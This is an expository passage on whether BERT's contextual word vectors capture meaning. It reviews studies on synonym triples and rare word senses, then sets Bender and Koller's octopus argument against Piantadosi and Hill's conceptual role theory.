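If the vectors were meanings, "coach" and "bus" should be close when both refer to the same vehicle, and "bicycle" should be further away. *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (Garcia, 2021) tested this with sets of three sentences, where two of the target words have the same meaning and the third has a different one. A model passes if the vectors for those two words are closer to each other than either is to the third, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

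These are the shares of English sets that passed, for BERT-base and for static fastText vectors:

| What the model has to tell apart | Sets | BERT-base | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uses of "coach" for a bus, one for a trainer | 52 | 0.981 | 0.308 |
| "Coach" and "bus", against "coach" for a trainer | 91 | 0.758 | 0.033 |
| "Coach" and "bus", against "bicycle" in the same context | 68 | 0.441 | 0.574 |

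BERT almost never confuses the two meanings of "coach", yet it fails on more than half of the sets with a different word in the same context. In English, it passed 30 of these sets and static embeddings passed 39, a difference of only nine because there are so few English sets. But Garcia found the same pattern in Galician, Portuguese and Spanish. Across all four languages, the BERT models passed 128 of 303 such sets and the static embeddings passed 184.

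Garcia combined the last four layers for these scores, which might seem to favour context over word form. The static embeddings still came out ahead in most cases when each layer was scored separately.

This probably happens because "coach" and "bicycle" both fit "We're going to the airport by ...", so attention adds much the same information to both. Over thousands of sentences, "bicycle" and "bus" appear with different words, and fastText's vectors reflect that. Averaging BERT's own vectors over many sentences would probably recover much of the difference. So the failure concerns the vector for one use, not everything the model has learned about the words. The failure is still what one would expect if that vector records a pattern of use, but it would be strange if the vector were the word's meaning. Synonymy was also among the relations that Cao and colleagues found hardest to read from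 ModernBERT.

Rare senses are a further test, because a model has seen few examples of their use. Gessler and Schneider (2021), in *BERT Has Uncommon Sense*, took one use of a word and ranked other uses of the same word by cosine similarity. The score is higher when uses in the same sense come near the top of the first 50. They counted a sense as rare if it made up less than a quarter of the word's uses. These are the results for nouns and verbs with fewer than 500 uses:

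| Ranking | Rare senses | Rare senses, after light fine-tuning | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.6 | 11.6 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 32.9 | 37.9 | 78.4 |
| BERT-base | 41.6 | 43.4 | 81.9 |
| Best possible | 82.0 | 82.0 | 93.9 |

RoBERTa was trained on far more text than BERT and beats it on GLUE, a standard set of language benchmarks, but it is almost nine points worse on rare senses. Fine-tuning on up to 2,500 words with supersense labels closed only part of the gap. A model can evidently do well on benchmarks without having vectors that separate senses well.

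The choice of layer may partly explain the size of the gap, because Gessler and Schneider used only the last layer. In the SemCor tests, the two models performed about equally well at their best layers, but RoBERTa's performance dropped more at the last layer. Repeating the ranking at layer 10 would show how much of RoBERTa's weakness remains.

One of BERT's rankings shows that it captures word meaning only partly. The query was a sentence in which someone who took pills had been "on about 20" a day. This sense of "on" accounts for 14 of 1,728 uses in the data, and BERT put 6 of them in its top 50. The closest matches were about being on cocaine and on sixty cigarettes a day, but BERT missed uses such as "high on drugs" and "drunk on Scotch". Gessler and Schneider suspect that BERT was mostly relying on grammar, since the three best matches all contained "I was on".

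### Could text alone be enough?

Suppose a better layer put "coach" next to "bus", and an experiment showed that BERT uses the difference between the two banks. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, would still deny that the model has learned meanings. They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of things that speakers intend to communicate, meaning is a set of pairs,

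M ⊆ E × I

A word's conventional meaning stays the same across its uses, and it also has to connect to the world, for example by letting someone check whether a sentence is true. A model trained only on text is given only members of E, so its training contains no information about which pairs belong to M.

They illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to predict one islander's replies so well that it can take over the small talk. Then the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick, and listening to more small talk wouldn't have changed that. Similarly, Bender and Koller argue, nobody should expect a model trained only on Java source code to give a program's output.

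They accept that BERT has learned what they call a "reflection" of meaning. This is close to the patterns-of-use claim. They also accept that other data, such as photos paired with text, could supply some of what is missing.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, that reference to things in the world is the key to meaning. "Justice" has meaning without any object to point at. People understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything it could refer to, which could include stamps that are microscopic, larger than a house or entirely online. Something is a stamp because of its relation to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part.

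Text can reveal such relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill cite a model that recovered much of the structure of colour space from text alone, and others that could match their structure to the real one after a few examples. Bender and Koller could answer that those examples supply the link to the world that text alone lacks.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that whether a model has meanings can be determined only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture or training task. If they are right, layer research matters more. The evidence from BERT is mixed, since the model separates the two meanings of "coach" but often misplaces "bicycle". Cao and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Ravichander and colleagues, in which a probe used BERT's vectors to judge whether one word names a broader category that includes another. The probe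 was over 90% accurate when the narrower word had appeared in the probe's training data, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. Much of the higher accuracy probably came from memorisation.

Closeness between vectors is also a crude measure of conceptual role. In Piantadosi and Hill's example, a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. Testing this requires evidence of how the model's states affect one another, as well as which vectors are close together.

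Layer experiments can therefore show whether a model has the relations that conceptual role theory requires, but not whether those relations are enough for meaning. BERT computes all its vectors from text, and Bender and Koller already grant that such vectors can reflect meaning. Researchers are divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of those working on language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

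The same work describes another reply, from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), which implies that layer experiments cannot settle part of the question. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in the same way. Two models could have identical weights even if one were trained on human writing and the other on the same text produced by a random process. If reference depends on the history of the words, only the model trained on human writing could refer to anything, even though every layer of the two models would be the same.
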